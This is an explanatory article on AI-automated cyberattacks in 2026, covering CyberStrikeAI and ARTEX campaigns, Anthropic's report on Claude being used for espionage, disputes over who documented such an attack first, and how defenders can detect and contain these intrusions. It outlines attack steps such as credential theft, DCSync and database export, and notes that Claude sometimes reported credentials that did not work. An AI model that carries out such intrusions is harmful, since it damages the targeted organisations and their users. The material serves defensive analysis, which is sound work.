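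The attackers who automated less still had some success. Three servers are too few to show whether automation helps, especially since the attackers chose different targets and TrendAI could see only what they had left on the servers. All three operations used simplified Chinese, but TrendAI found no evidence that the same operator ran them. In every case the attackers got in through an ordinary weakness, such as an outdated system or a default password. As TrendAI put it, "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors", and AI lets attackers check many more systems.

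### The internet provider

Microsoft's report of 1 December describes the fastest of the four campaigns. Seven minutes after the first activity Microsoft detected, the attackers were querying an internet provider's subscriber records. These contained names, addresses, telephone numbers, account identifiers, connection locations and details identifying customers' equipment, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). Within 13 minutes, the attackers had put web shells on three more servers.

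The attackers started on a Linux server that ran a web application written for the provider. Its files contained what they needed to reach the database. When some logins failed, they tried other accounts and service names until they got in. They then examined the database's structure, counted records, took samples and combined subscriber details from different places. To reach the other servers, they checked the application's settings to see which systems it connected to, then sent those systems test requests until they found a function that accepted uploads. The Hacker News reports that the attackers did much of this in parallel, collecting data while still spreading to other machines.

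Both times count from the first command Microsoft recovered, so they leave out any time the attackers may have spent beforehand studying the application or buying access to it. The education attackers also had a longer route to their goal. They mapped a Windows domain and took over its administrator accounts, whereas the provider's web server could already reach the valuable data. The difference between 13 minutes and several days is therefore weak evidence that either group used the tool better.

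Microsoft connected the intrusion to CyberStrikeAI because the compromised machines communicated with an address where the tool's console was running. It cautioned that this evidence didn't establish that the intrusion was fully autonomous, that the attackers had controlled the machines through CyberStrikeAI throughout, or how the operator and the AI had divided the work.

The seven similar intrusions hit organizations including government bodies, retailers, telecommunications companies and a railway provider. Microsoft has not confirmed that they were CyberStrikeAI operations or that they belong to one campaign. Another framework using the same language models could well produce similar commands, so the resemblance may come from the models.

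### ThreatBook's purchase and withdrawal

ThreatBook announced the purchase on 30 September 2026, according to its *News Releases*, and said it was meant to improve the company's AI security products (ThreatBook, 2026). On 16 October it launched RedAgents, a service that gives customers access to several AI tools for penetration testing, including a closed-source edition of CyberStrikeAI with extra features. Infosecurity Magazine describes the company as based in Singapore and Hong Kong, while Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) calls it China-based.

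ThreatBook kept maintaining the free version for about two months. The Japan campaign and at least some of the education attacks took place in that period. That timing doesn't make the company a participant, since it had no control over who downloaded the tool. In November, ThreatBook claimed to own ARTEX and began selling an edition called ARTEX Pro. Microsoft, which has investigated several ARTEX campaigns, does not link the company to them.

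ThreatBook removed CyberStrikeAI from GitHub on 26 November, saying that attackers were increasingly using such frameworks to attack faster and on a larger scale. By then, more than 7,000 GitHub users had starred the project, which is how they bookmark projects they like. ThreatBook said that "technology is neutral" and that only security teams should have the most advanced attack techniques. It now offers the tool only to companies whose identity it has verified, and says it can cut off anyone who misuses it.

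The decision also suits ThreatBook commercially, because anyone who wants a maintained version must now become a customer. The stated reason may still be true, since a company that sells security products would not want its name in reports on break-ins.

### Does withdrawing such a tool work?

According to Microsoft, the attackers at the internet provider replaced their CyberStrikeAI console with a modified version of ARTEX, renamed "Hounded", in the month before its report. ThreatBook's withdrawal came only five days before the report, so it probably didn't cause the switch. ARTEX had itself been withdrawn by its developer in October, but the attackers were still able to use and modify it. The firewall attacker had also switched tools. The same server had been running HexStrike AI in December 2025.

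ARTEX had been public for only about three months when its author, who uses the name Autumn-27, withdrew it. In a statement quoted by Phillips (2026), in *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies*, Autumn-27 blamed misuse and said there would be no more public versions or support. Copies continued to spread. Several organizations have since counted the servers running ARTEX:

- In a report of 5 November, the scanning company Censys found 1,465 with a console open to the internet. About 650 of these were in two blocks of identically configured hosting, so a few operators may account for many of them.
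- The FBI gave a figure of more than 1,600 on 13 November.
- On 23 November the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that scans the internet for security problems, found more than 4,200 servers running AI attack frameworks. ARTEX made up 87 percent of them, or about 3,650, and CyberStrikeAI 6 percent, or about 250.

These organizations may search differently, so their figures can't simply be combined to measure growth. Shadowserver's total rose by more than 500 in a single day, which could reflect better detection as much as new servers. The totals also include legitimate testers' servers. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026) reports that another company, Infrawatch, saw the number of ARTEX servers rise sharply in early November, after the withdrawal, and counted more than 130 variants.

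Withdrawing ARTEX did not stop it from spreading, though it might have spread even faster if its author had left it up, because attacks on South Korean banks were just making it famous. CyberStrikeAI was public for more than a year, four times as long as ARTEX, so people have had more time to save copies. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026), Censys found CyberStrikeAI on 70 of the servers that ran ARTEX, so some operators already have both tools.

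For *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, Cox (2026) spoke to people who host copies of ARTEX. One of them, who goes by Racem, refused to take a copy down, arguing that this would remove "the maintained version and its fixes, not the capability". That argument is reasonable for a single copy, but it assumes that a maintained version is worth more than an abandoned one. If everyone who maintains a copy reasons this way, attackers will always have an up-to-date version. Withdrawing the official version can at least end its updates and make it harder for newcomers to find a copy they trust. ThreatBook has warned users that unofficial copies of CyberStrikeAI may put their own security at risk, which should worry criminals too. Withdrawal does little to hinder attackers who can maintain the code themselves, like those who made Hounded.

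### Should such tools be open in the first place?

Defenders have used open attack tools for decades to find out what an intruder could do in their networks. Attackers use them too; Cox cites Russian state hackers who used Metasploit. Openness also helps researchers who never run the tools against anyone, because they can install a copy in a laboratory, study its traffic and write rules that detect it. Jiwoo Jung, who also hosts a copy of ARTEX, makes this argument. On 3 November someone whose service had been attacked with ARTEX asked him to take the project down or restrict it until it had safeguards. He kept it up, pointed to terms of use that allow only authorized testing, and suggested working with the police.

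Closing a tool can also shut out the defenders with the least money. A small college in Africa or Latin America may not pass ThreatBook's checks or be able to afford the paid edition, while an attacker can keep using an old copy. But such a college may have nobody to run the tool or fix the weaknesses it finds. A much simpler scanner could also have found many of the weaknesses in the Amazon and TrendAI cases, such as default passwords and exposed management pages.

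The case against openness is stronger for AI frameworks than for older tools. Metasploit supplies ready-made attacks, but its user still has to decide what to do next. With CyberStrikeAI, a model can make many of those decisions. Jung himself says that the speed of hacking and the skill it requires have changed. Attackers also benefit more from the automation than defenders do, because they can point a framework at hundreds of organizations and ignore the failures, while a defender has to fix each weakness the framework reports.

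Selling only to approved customers does not always prevent misuse either. Shellter, which sells tools that help penetration testers get past security software, had vetted the buyers of one of its products since February 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Team Tool Developer Shellter Admits ‘Misuse’ by Adversaries* reports that in 2025 the security company Elastic found criminals using a copy to install data-stealing programs. Vetting still helped, because Shellter could trace the copy to one customer and withhold the next version. Shellter complained that Elastic had known about the misuse for months without telling it, and that it had nearly sent that customer an improved version in the meantime.

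Police action has achieved more against Cobalt Strike, a commercial framework that criminals have long used in pirated copies. Its maker, Fortra, said in 2025 that an operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency had helped cut the number of pirated copies seen in the wild by 80 percent. ThreatBook would have a much weaker basis for demanding the removal of CyberStrikeAI copies made before 26 November, because open-source licenses normally let people keep and share the code.

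## Was this the first attack of its kind to be analysed in detail?

No, Kaspersky's claim is too broad to be true. A year earlier, Anthropic had described an espionage campaign in which an AI agent did most of the hacking, and CrowdStrike published a technical report on the ARTEX campaign four days before Kaspersky did. A much narrower claim, about one tool and one kind of reconstruction, is probably true.

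### What exactly did Kaspersky claim?

According to the translated headline of the Russian release that CNews published on 2 November, Kaspersky had presented "the first detailed technical analysis of a real attack on organizations, automated with AI". In the text below the headline, the company described a detailed technical analysis of the whole attack chain but did not call it the first, and neither did Nikita Nazarov in his long quotation. Press offices often write headlines, so the researchers may never have made the claim. Help Net Security quoted them at some length without repeating the claim.

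Kaspersky changed the wording in its forecast of 30 November, which said its experts "for the first time described a real cyberattack automated with the CyberStrikeAI framework", as CNews reported in Russian. The new wording limits the claim to attacks with one tool, rather than attacks with AI in general, and omits the words "detailed technical analysis". The Russian sentence could mean either that nobody had described such an attack before or only that Kaspersky's experts hadn't. The second claim is hard to dispute but would be a minor achievement.

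The dispute is about who first documented such an attack properly. Kaspersky didn't claim in either version that the attack itself was the first of its kind, and such a claim would have been wrong. CrowdStrike saw roughly 45 attacks with AI agents in September 2026 and another 126 in October by the time it published its report, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike*. Kaspersky observed the attacks on educational organizations in the same two months.

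### What would count as the first?

"Real" in the headline requires an actual victim, which excludes laboratory demonstrations and programs like CLOSEDQUORUM that nobody has been seen using. "Automated with AI" should mean that a model chose actions during the intrusion. Otherwise the claim would also cover attacks in which a criminal had a chatbot write malware beforehand, and others analysed those years before Kaspersky.

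"Detailed technical analysis" is vaguer. At a minimum, such an analysis should reasonably teach other defenders enough to recognize the same attackers or tools in their own networks. Kaspersky also promised to cover the whole chain, from reconnaissance to full compromise of the domain, so the analysis should follow an intrusion from the break-in to full compromise.

Kaspersky's case only partly meets these conditions. The victims are real, though unnamed. The evidence that a model chose the commands is mostly indirect, and Kaspersky's account begins after someone had compromised a SQL Server and doesn't explain how they did it. Rejecting an earlier report because it leaves out a stage would therefore mean rejecting Kaspersky's too.

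### Anthropic's report of November 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group tried to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It succeeded in a few cases.

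The attackers built their own framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They connected it to ordinary penetration testing tools through the Model Context Protocol, the same standard that CyberStrikeAI uses. The framework split an attack into small jobs, such as scanning a server or testing a stolen password, and gave them to separate Claude agents. A person entered the target and later approved the most consequential steps: the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials to reach other systems, and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic estimated that each campaign needed perhaps four to six such decisions.

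The report gives working times for both the model and the person in two examples. In the first, Claude scanned a target, found a flaw, wrote a program to exploit it and, after approval, used it to get in and look around. This took the model one to four hours and the person two to 10 minutes. In the second, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, extracted account details, created an account for later access and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. This took the model two to six hours and the person five to 20 minutes.

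Together, the examples come to three to 10 hours of the model's work and seven to 30 minutes of a person's. Kaspersky's release gives no comparable figures. If the operator in the education case supervised the model as lightly, the roughly six hours of reported activity would have needed about 15 minutes of the operator's attention. But GTG-1002 had a custom framework and, in Anthropic's judgment, ample resources, so an operator using a free download may have needed to spend more time.

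One of GTG-1002's approval points came just before the model used stolen credentials on other systems. The attackers in the education case were inactive for a few days at about the same point, so the model may have been waiting for its operator.

Anthropic's best-known figure is that AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the work. The company estimated this from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, not by counting commands. In the full report, the figure refers to "tactical" work, while in the shorter summary it refers to the campaign. Humans chose the victims and built the framework, which don't count as tactical work, so their share of the whole campaign may well have been larger than 10 to 20 percent.

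Anthropic has much better evidence than Kaspersky that a model was directing the intrusion, because the attackers were using Anthropic's own service. It could see what they asked for and what the model did, including its mistakes. Claude sometimes reported credentials that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Kaspersky's release and Help Net Security's article don't mention any mistakes by the model in the education case, though it probably made some.

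The report is weaker on technical detail. It names no victims and gives no server addresses, file names or other traces that another company could search for. Its examples come from different victims, so a reader can't follow one intrusion from start to finish, and it does not describe the takeover of a Windows domain. Outsiders could also do little to check its figures. Anthropic first wrote in its summary that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

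Even so, other companies treat the report as the first account of such an attack. In October 2026, for example, the Russian security company F6 called GTG-1002's operation the first publicly documented cyberattack with a high degree of AI involvement. CNews published F6's statement shortly before it published Kaspersky's headline.

### The ARTEX campaigns of October 2026

Researchers publicized three campaigns that used ARTEX in October, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. CrowdStrike found the framework in attacks on South Korean financial institutions and thought one person based in China was probably responsible. Microsoft found that Storm-0940, a China-aligned group, had used it in several attacks, including the compromise of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, and had sometimes gained privileged cloud access in under three hours.

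The third campaign is the most serious challenge to Kaspersky's claim. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) appeared on 29 October. Vapor Panda, an espionage group active since 2021, began using ARTEX on 17 October and directed attacks in at least 14 countries from a single ARTEX server over the following 11 days. The targets included 19 US organizations in fields such as pharmaceuticals, semiconductors and nuclear technology, according to The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*.

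ARTEX divided the work among a main agent, planners and workers. They recorded what they learned in a shared graph of facts and the links between them, so if one agent found a password, the others could use it. The agents also tried several routes into an organization at once and changed their approach when one failed.

At a pharmaceutical company, the agent got in by using a login statement that lacked the digital signature needed to prove who had issued it, along with a flaw in how a program processed XML, a common data format. This let it reach an internal service that gives cloud servers their settings and temporary credentials. Help Net Security reports that the agent worked its way up from there to an enterprise administrator account. In Active Directory, that term normally means an account with power over every domain in the organization, more than a domain administrator has. If CrowdStrike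 used the term in this sense, it had already described an AI agent that started outside the network and got further than the attackers in Kaspersky's case.

CrowdStrike also had direct evidence of how the operator and the agents worked together, because it recovered transcripts in which the operator's messages were marked "human instruction". The operator told the agents to write web shells, extract domain administrators' passwords and list which machines had security software. In one case, the operator asked for Windows machines without CrowdStrike's own product. These orders were fairly specific, so this operator was doing more than choosing victims and setting broad goals, although the agents still had to work out the commands.

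The pace of the commands fits this. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that a person typing commands usually issues up to 40 an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500, The Vanguard USA reported. In another case, Google's researchers saw ARTEX produce 27 events in 23 seconds. A prewritten script can be just as fast, but Vapor Panda's transcripts show that a model was involved.

It is less clear how many of the attacks succeeded. CrowdStrike had confirmed nine break-ins, but it told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 of the targets had been compromised, a figure that includes cases in which it had only moderate confidence. The nine confirmed break-ins are the better comparison with the incident Kaspersky reconstructed, because the attackers certainly got in there too.

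### How the reports compare

| Report | Real victims | Did a model choose actions? | How far the account follows an intrusion | Technical detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Yes, a handful | Yes, seen in the company's own service | From break-in to data theft, with examples from different victims | Stages and working times, but no traces to search for |
| Microsoft, October 2026 | Yes | Probably, since the attackers used ARTEX | From first targeting to privileged cloud access | How ARTEX is built and behaves |
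| CrowdStrike, October 2026 | Yes, nine confirmed | Yes, seen in transcripts | From break-in to an enterprise administrator account at one company | Weaknesses used, and traces to search for |
| Kaspersky, November 2026 | Yes, number unknown | Probably, inferred from the tool and timing | From a compromised server to domain administrator accounts and a database export | Techniques, length of each stage and detection names |

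CrowdStrike's report meets all four conditions at least as well as Kaspersky's, except that it seems to cover each victim more briefly. The headline is therefore wrong unless "detailed" means a long account of a single network. Anthropic's report contradicts the headline only if the analysis doesn't have to include technical traces.

The education attacks weren't the first case in Latin America either. Trend Micro had tracked AI-assisted attacks on governments, banks, airlines and retailers in the region since late 2025. It learned how one group worked from a C2 server the attackers had left exposed, and it found a second group with very similar methods. Unit 42 also had cases in Mexico and Ecuador. F6 mentioned a group attacking organizations in Mexico. The group used OpenAI's technology to analyze the victims' internal servers, then passed the results to Claude, which served as an interactive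 assistant during the break-ins. These companies use different names for the groups, so some of the cases may be the same.

The Mexican case F6 described also shows that the condition about the model's role is hard to apply, because an interactive assistant may suggest every command while a person decides whether to run it. This may also have happened in the education case.

### Was it the first account of a CyberStrikeAI attack?

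Kaspersky's narrower claim of 30 November, that it was the first to describe a real attack automated with CyberStrikeAI, is wrong if taken literally. By 23 October, 10 days before Kaspersky's report, TrendAI had published its analysis of the CyberStrikeAI installation used against Japan and had confirmed serious compromises at some of the targets.

Other earlier reports had less evidence. TechNadu's *CyberStrikeAI Deployed in Over 600 FortiGate Attacks Targeting 55 Countries* had connected the tool to the firewall campaign in the spring, although its exact role there is uncertain. In October, F6 said it had found a trace of CyberStrikeAI on a machine belonging to PhantomCore, a group that attacks Russian companies. F6 inferred that the group uses the tool in its attacks but didn't describe one.

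Kaspersky does have an advantage over TrendAI, because it had detections from the victims' computers and networks and could put the events in one network in order. TrendAI worked from the attackers' server, which is more useful for learning what the framework tried to do than what happened to a particular victim.

Kaspersky was probably the first to publish a stage-by-stage reconstruction of a single CyberStrikeAI intrusion that ended in control of a Windows domain. CrowdStrike's pharmaceutical case is a strong rival if attacks with other tools count, and TrendAI came first if the analysis doesn't have to be limited to a single intrusion. Earlier cases may also be missing from the public record, because companies that investigate break-ins often give their findings only to the victim.

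### The best case for Kaspersky

Defenders can learn things from one complete timeline that a report on 200 targets may not show. For example, the two-week pause in the education case gave the victim time to notice the compromised server. Kaspersky also deserves credit for publishing the day of manual work, because it could have started the timeline at the implant to make the story about AI more impressive.

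Other researchers could also check part of the analysis because CyberStrikeAI was still public when Kaspersky published, whereas GTG-1002's framework was private.

The order of publication in October and November is weak evidence of who did the work first. Kaspersky had been observing attacks since September, and Vapor Panda didn't start using ARTEX until the middle of October. CrowdStrike published its report 12 days after the campaign began. Kaspersky may have started earlier and published later because it spent longer on a more careful reconstruction, but a headline that claims a first still has to be true on the day it appears.

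Some commentators value scale more than a reconstruction of one case. Trent (2026), in *ARTEX at Scale*, wrote that for most of 2026, until CrowdStrike's report, accounts of attacks by AI agents were "mostly laboratory or single-engagement anecdotes". By that standard, Kaspersky's reconstruction was the older, single-engagement kind of report. Trent's description leaves out too much, since Anthropic had reported on 30 targets in 2025 and Amazon on more than 600 firewalls in February. A single engagement is also the right thing to study for anyone who wants to know how attackers take over a domain.

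The best account would combine a victim's timeline with the attackers' own records. On 11 November, the security company CloudSEK described such records, which it had found on an exposed server belonging to Silent Lynx, a group that spies on governments in Central Asia. According to Antoniuk, the server held more than a dozen gigabytes of data, including stolen documents and a record of the work of an AI agent called Hermes. The operator gave the agent instructions in Russian through the messaging service Telegram and could do so from a phone. The agent helped with reconnaissance, collected data and erased traces from the victims' machines. With similar records, Kaspersky could have shown which commands in the education case came from the model and which came from a person.

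### Automated does not mean autonomous

Kaspersky called the attack automated, but neither it nor the companies behind the ARTEX reports claimed that no person was involved. Alena Shander, who leads cyberattack research at F6, said in October that her company had not yet seen a fully autonomous AI attack in real conditions. Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group also saw no evidence of hacking without a person in the loop, according to iTnews.

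In mid-November, Google reported that AI had discovered and exploited vulnerabilities without human involvement. This is a first in how independently AI can find and use a weakness, a step that people took by hand in Kaspersky's case, as far as anyone knows. Kaspersky's claim is about the quality of an account of a whole intrusion, most of which happens after the break-in, so Google's report doesn't contradict it. Nor does the report contradict Nambiar, because an attacker who has exploited a flaw still has to find the valuable data, reach it and get it out.

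In a fully autonomous attack, the AI would also have to choose the victim. GTG-1002, Vapor Panda and probably the operator in the education case all chose their own targets. Choosing a target takes little time, so automating it would save little labor, but it would make it much harder to say who had decided to attack a particular school.

### Why do security companies compete to be first?

Claims of a first were common in 2025 and 2026. In one summary, Anthropic claimed both the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly without people and the first case of an AI agent getting into confirmed high-value targets. Meyers told CyberScoop that this was "the first time that we're seeing" a state-linked attacker use AI agents at such a scale. ITPro reported that Bitdefender called the 3AM attack on UK schools the "first case of this kind".

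These claims could all be true because each has different qualifiers. Meyers limited his claim to state hackers, to scale and to what his own company had seen. The last limit is appropriate because a security company mostly sees its own customers' machines. Anthropic likewise acknowledged that it could see only how people used Claude. No company can know what its competitors have found and kept confidential, so "first documented" is usually the most anyone can support.

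A company benefits from a first because journalists have a reason to cover it and people who write about the subject later keep mentioning the company. Kaspersky's release described the attack and then promoted the company's products, so wider coverage also meant more readers for the sales pitch. The researchers may want recognition too, especially after weeks of work on a case whose victims they can't name.

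A company risks little by exaggerating a claim to be first. Hardly anyone compares a press release with a year of other companies' reports, and competitors who could object are often making similar claims. The exaggeration may do more harm to customers, because a school that believes it is facing an entirely new kind of attack may buy a new product when it should first have secured an old database server.

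## How can such an attack be detected and stopped?

Existing security tools can detect most steps of such an attack, whether a person or a model chose the commands. Acting on an alert in time is harder. In the incident Kaspersky reconstructed, the attackers probably left warning signs for several days, but they exported a database less than an hour after the final stage began.

### Does AI make an intrusion harder to detect?

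In a passage quoted by Help Net Security, Kaspersky's researchers wrote that AI "does not yet present fundamentally new challenges for detection". They argued that the model operates on the attackers' server, while the actions carried out on the victim's computer are familiar. To steal credentials from LSASS, for example, a program has to open that process's memory. Security software can watch for this whether a person or an AI gave the command.

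CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, supports this. It names CyberStrikeAI among the tools that let attackers work faster and try more routes, but adds that such tools don't change the attackers' techniques or the flaws they target. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Neither agency sells security software, so their support is stronger evidence than another vendor's. But both were describing techniques and weaknesses, and a familiar technique can still be harder to catch if the attack finishes sooner.

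The table lists the trace that each step normally leaves. The numbers are those Windows gives to the events in its security log.

| Step | Trace | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Manual work through SQL Server | The database program starts system commands, which it rarely does in normal use | EDR on the server |
| Keeping access | A new scheduled task | EDR, or the machine's log (4698) |
| Contact with the C2 server | Repeated outgoing connections to an unfamiliar address | Firewall logs or a network sensor |
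| Mapping the domain | One machine requests long lists of users, groups and computers | Network sensor or EDR |
| Kerberoasting | One account requests tickets for many services, often with outdated encryption | Domain controller's log (4769) |
| AS-REP roasting | A ticket request without proof of the password | Domain controller's log (4768) |
| Dumping LSASS memory | An unusual program opens the memory of LSASS | EDR on that machine |
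| DCSync | A machine that isn't a domain controller requests a copy of directory data | Domain controller's log (4662) or a network sensor |
| Golden Ticket | Someone uses a TGT that no domain controller has a record of issuing | Logs of all domain controllers, compared |
| Lateral movement | An administrator's account logs in between machines that rarely connect | Log of the machine being entered (4624) |
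| Database export | An unusually large read, then a large outgoing transfer | Database audit log and firewall logs |

The attackers may not have used all of these techniques. In its release, Kaspersky named four kinds of activity that its products had detected: credential theft, malicious tasks, C2 traffic and suspicious queries about domain structure.

A replication request from a machine that isn't a domain controller is a strong sign of an attack, because a university has only a few domain controllers and seldom adds one. The main exception is a server that synchronizes the directory with a cloud service, which an administrator can list in advance. Directory queries are a weak sign by themselves, since inventory software also retrieves lists of every computer. Golden Tickets are hard to spot because any domain controller could have issued a genuine ticket, so the defender has to compare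 the logs of all of them.

Defenders can use an attack's traces only if the logs recorded and kept them. Windows doesn't record new scheduled tasks in its security log unless an administrator turns that on, and a busy domain controller may overwrite its log within days. CISA recommends storing logs on a separate, tamper-protected platform, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. A separate platform matters here because an attacker with a domain administrator account can erase the logs on every machine in the domain.

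Looking for suspicious behavior is more reliable than looking for known malicious files. Kaspersky's products recognize the CyberStrikeAI implant, but attackers can alter an open-source program until its files no longer match known versions. The 3AM attack on UK schools left hardly any malicious files to detect. ITPro reported that, apart from the program that encrypts files, the attacker used only legitimate tools, most of them built into Windows.

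### If Kaspersky's products detected the attack, why did it succeed?

Kaspersky reported that its products had detected the attackers' behavior, yet the attackers took over domain administrator accounts. Neither the release nor Help Net Security's article explains this or mentions whether the alerts appeared during the attack, whether anyone read them, or whether the software was set to block what it found.

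EDR software can block a suspicious program automatically, or it can raise an alert and leave the decision to a person. Some organizations choose alerts only, because a mistaken block can interrupt payroll or an exam. If the victim had chosen alerts only and nobody was monitoring them, the software could have detected every step of the attack without slowing it down.

Kaspersky may also have found the activity afterwards. EDR software stores records of what programs did, and analysts can search old records with new rules. "Detected" would then be accurate even if the victim received no warning at the time.

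Security software normally deletes or quarantines a file it recognizes as malicious, but the implant stayed in use for days. Either Kaspersky's product didn't yet recognize it, the product wasn't running on that machine, or someone had turned blocking off. The first is quite plausible, because security companies often create a detection name only after examining a new program. Gaps in coverage are also common, and CrowdStrike warned after the ARTEX campaign that detection helps only where an organization has deployed it.

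Alternatively, the detections may have come from other victims. Kaspersky listed them for the attacks in general, and its products may have stopped some of those attacks early. The release gives no example of this, though one would have helped Kaspersky promote its products.

In the Russian version of the release, which CNews published, Nikita Nazarov said that well-configured products could detect the techniques and successfully withstand them. In the Turkish version, *Kaspersky, eğitim kurumlarına yönelik yapay zeka ajanlı saldırıları ortaya çıkardı*, he said that they could detect the techniques and help stop them. The Turkish wording fits the evidence better, because Kaspersky has shown that its products can detect this kind of attack but has published no evidence that they stopped one.

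### How long do defenders have?

Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, said in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert can arrive within seconds, but the decision to take a working system offline can still take an hour. The final stage of the education attack took less than an hour.

Suppose the first credential theft in that stage set off an alert after five minutes. A technician reads it 15 minutes later and takes another 15 minutes to confirm that it is real, finishing at minute 35. If the technician then needs an hour to get permission to disconnect the server, it stays connected until minute 95, at least 35 minutes after the attackers exported the database. With permission given in advance, the technician could disconnect it at minute 35 and might save the data. Software that isolates a machine automatically could do so at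 about minute six.

These times also depend on someone being at work. If the attackers sent their commands during the same UTC+8 office hours in which their servers restarted, it was evening or night in much of Latin America and 2 a.m. to 10 a.m. in Nigeria. A technician in either place would have been at home for most of those hours.

However, the defenders could have acted before the final hour, and responding to the early signs, even slowly, would have helped this victim more than reacting quickly at the end. The implant had set up its persistence days earlier, which could have triggered an alert about a new task, and the mapping of the domain then went on for hours. A technician who checked the alerts every morning would have had two or three chances to act before the final stage. The two-week pause before the implant had given the defenders even more time.

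Other attacks leave much less time, and a daily check of the alerts would be too slow to stop them. The attackers at the internet provider were reading subscriber records seven minutes after the first command Microsoft recovered. Elastic, a security software company, found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection, according to MeriTalk.

Responding is also a lot of work for a small team. In a Securelist analysis of incidents at educational institutions in Brazil, Kaspersky wrote that most attacks lasted from a few minutes to a couple of hours, while the technical response took 9.6 hours on average. That figure includes investigation and recovery after the attackers had stopped, so it doesn't measure reaction time, but it is more than a full working day for one technician.

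### What automatic containment can and cannot do

In automatic containment, EDR software usually cuts a computer off from the network, except for a connection to the security console. The implant can no longer collect commands, and the attackers can't use that computer to reach others. Investigators can still examine the computer.

The software will sometimes isolate the wrong machine. Suppose it does this to each computer once every 10,000 days on average. A university with 1,000 computers would then have one wrongly isolated about every 10 days. That is tolerable for a library computer, but much less so for the enrollment server in the first week of term. Isolating a domain controller could stop logins across the campus, so the software should respond to a DCSync alert by isolating the machine that made the request and disabling the account it used.

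A sensible compromise is to let the software isolate ordinary computers by itself and to name someone who may disconnect important servers without further approval. CISA tells organizations to designate people with the authority to contain an attack. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, drew on a private briefing with more than 800 security chiefs, some of whose organizations had been hit by AI frameworks. In a draft quoted by Help Net Security, it listed approval chains that still need human sign-off among the hardest problems for defenders. John Harmon of Elastic, by contrast, wants people to keep control of critical decisions. A university can avoid approval delays and still keep people in control if its managers decide in advance which machines the software may disconnect.

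Isolating a machine doesn't invalidate stolen credentials. If the attackers have already copied an administrator's password hash, they can use it from another machine, so defenders also have to disable the account. Isolation also works much better before the attackers control the domain, since a domain administrator may be able to switch off security software.

Once attackers have had that control, the organization has to look for added accounts and tasks as well as delete the implant. It also has to change the password of the KRBTGT account so that forged Golden Tickets stop working. The password has to be changed twice because Windows continues to accept the previous key. Administrators normally wait at least 10 hours, the default lifetime of a ticket, between the two changes so that logged-in users don't lose access.

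### Do AI agents make more noise?

Infosecurity Magazine reports that quick adaptation and duplicated work in the attack on the internet provider left what Microsoft called a large behavioral footprint. Each failed login or blocked connection can leave a record, so an agent that keeps trying leaves many. The Hacker News lists examples from Microsoft's report: the attackers tried one login after another, revised their own database tool several times, and repaired a program that had misread addresses.

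Microsoft advises defenders to look for a failed attempt that is quickly followed by a different method while other activity continues. A web server that fails to log in to four database accounts in two minutes, succeeds with a fifth and then starts contacting other servers is much more suspicious than a single rejected password, since people often mistype passwords. Microsoft also warns defenders not to assume that an attack moves through its stages in order. A technician who finds credential theft on one machine should immediately check whether data is leaving another.

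The noise an attack generates can hide it as well as reveal it. Fastly's *Defending Against ARTEX and Agentic Offensive Frameworks* reports that the Cloud Security Alliance warned, in guidance published on 25 November, that logging systems and other defensive tools may slow down or fail under the load. Fastly has an interest in this warning because it recommends its own web protection products as part of the answer, but a school can easily test the warning by checking whether its log storage fills up on a busy day.

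Much of this may not apply to the education attacks. The release and Help Net Security's article mention no bursts of failed attempts in those attacks, and password guessing after Kerberoasting leaves no failed logins. An operator can also tell an agent to work slowly. Current tools favor speed over stealth, but that could change.

Decoys exploit an agent's thoroughness, which may not last. Britain's NCSC recommends placing tripwires where no legitimate user would go, to give early warning and waste the agent's time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. In a Windows domain, the decoy can be a service account that no service uses. An administrator gives it a long random password and sets an alert for any request for its ticket. Nobody has a legitimate reason to request that ticket, so an alert would very likely mean Kerberoasting.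 The setup takes perhaps an hour and costs no money. The Cloud Security Alliance cautions that decoys will have to change as the frameworks do.

### What should a school with few staff do first?

Kaspersky's release recommends monitoring computers and the network, giving security staff up-to-date information about threats, and watching the systems around the clock. It pairs each recommendation with one of the company's own products or services. The advice is reasonable, but a small college may have no security staff to use the information, and none of the measures closes the route through the database server. Kaspersky's older guidelines for education, published by Zawya, also promote the company's training platform, but they are more useful to such a college because they include software updates, access controls and tested backups.

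Government guidance starts with reducing what attackers can reach. The measures below also start there, and those that need little money or daily attention come first.

1. Take database servers off the internet. The attackers in this incident worked through a compromised SQL Server, so this is where the school could have stopped them earliest. A firewall should let only the applications that need the database connect to it, and an administrator should turn off the feature that lets the database run system commands. The firewall should also stop the server from contacting arbitrary internet addresses, which would cut an implant off from its C2 server. None of this is certain to work. The attackers may have come in through a website that used the database, and those at the internet provider got around blocked connections by relaying traffic through another machine.

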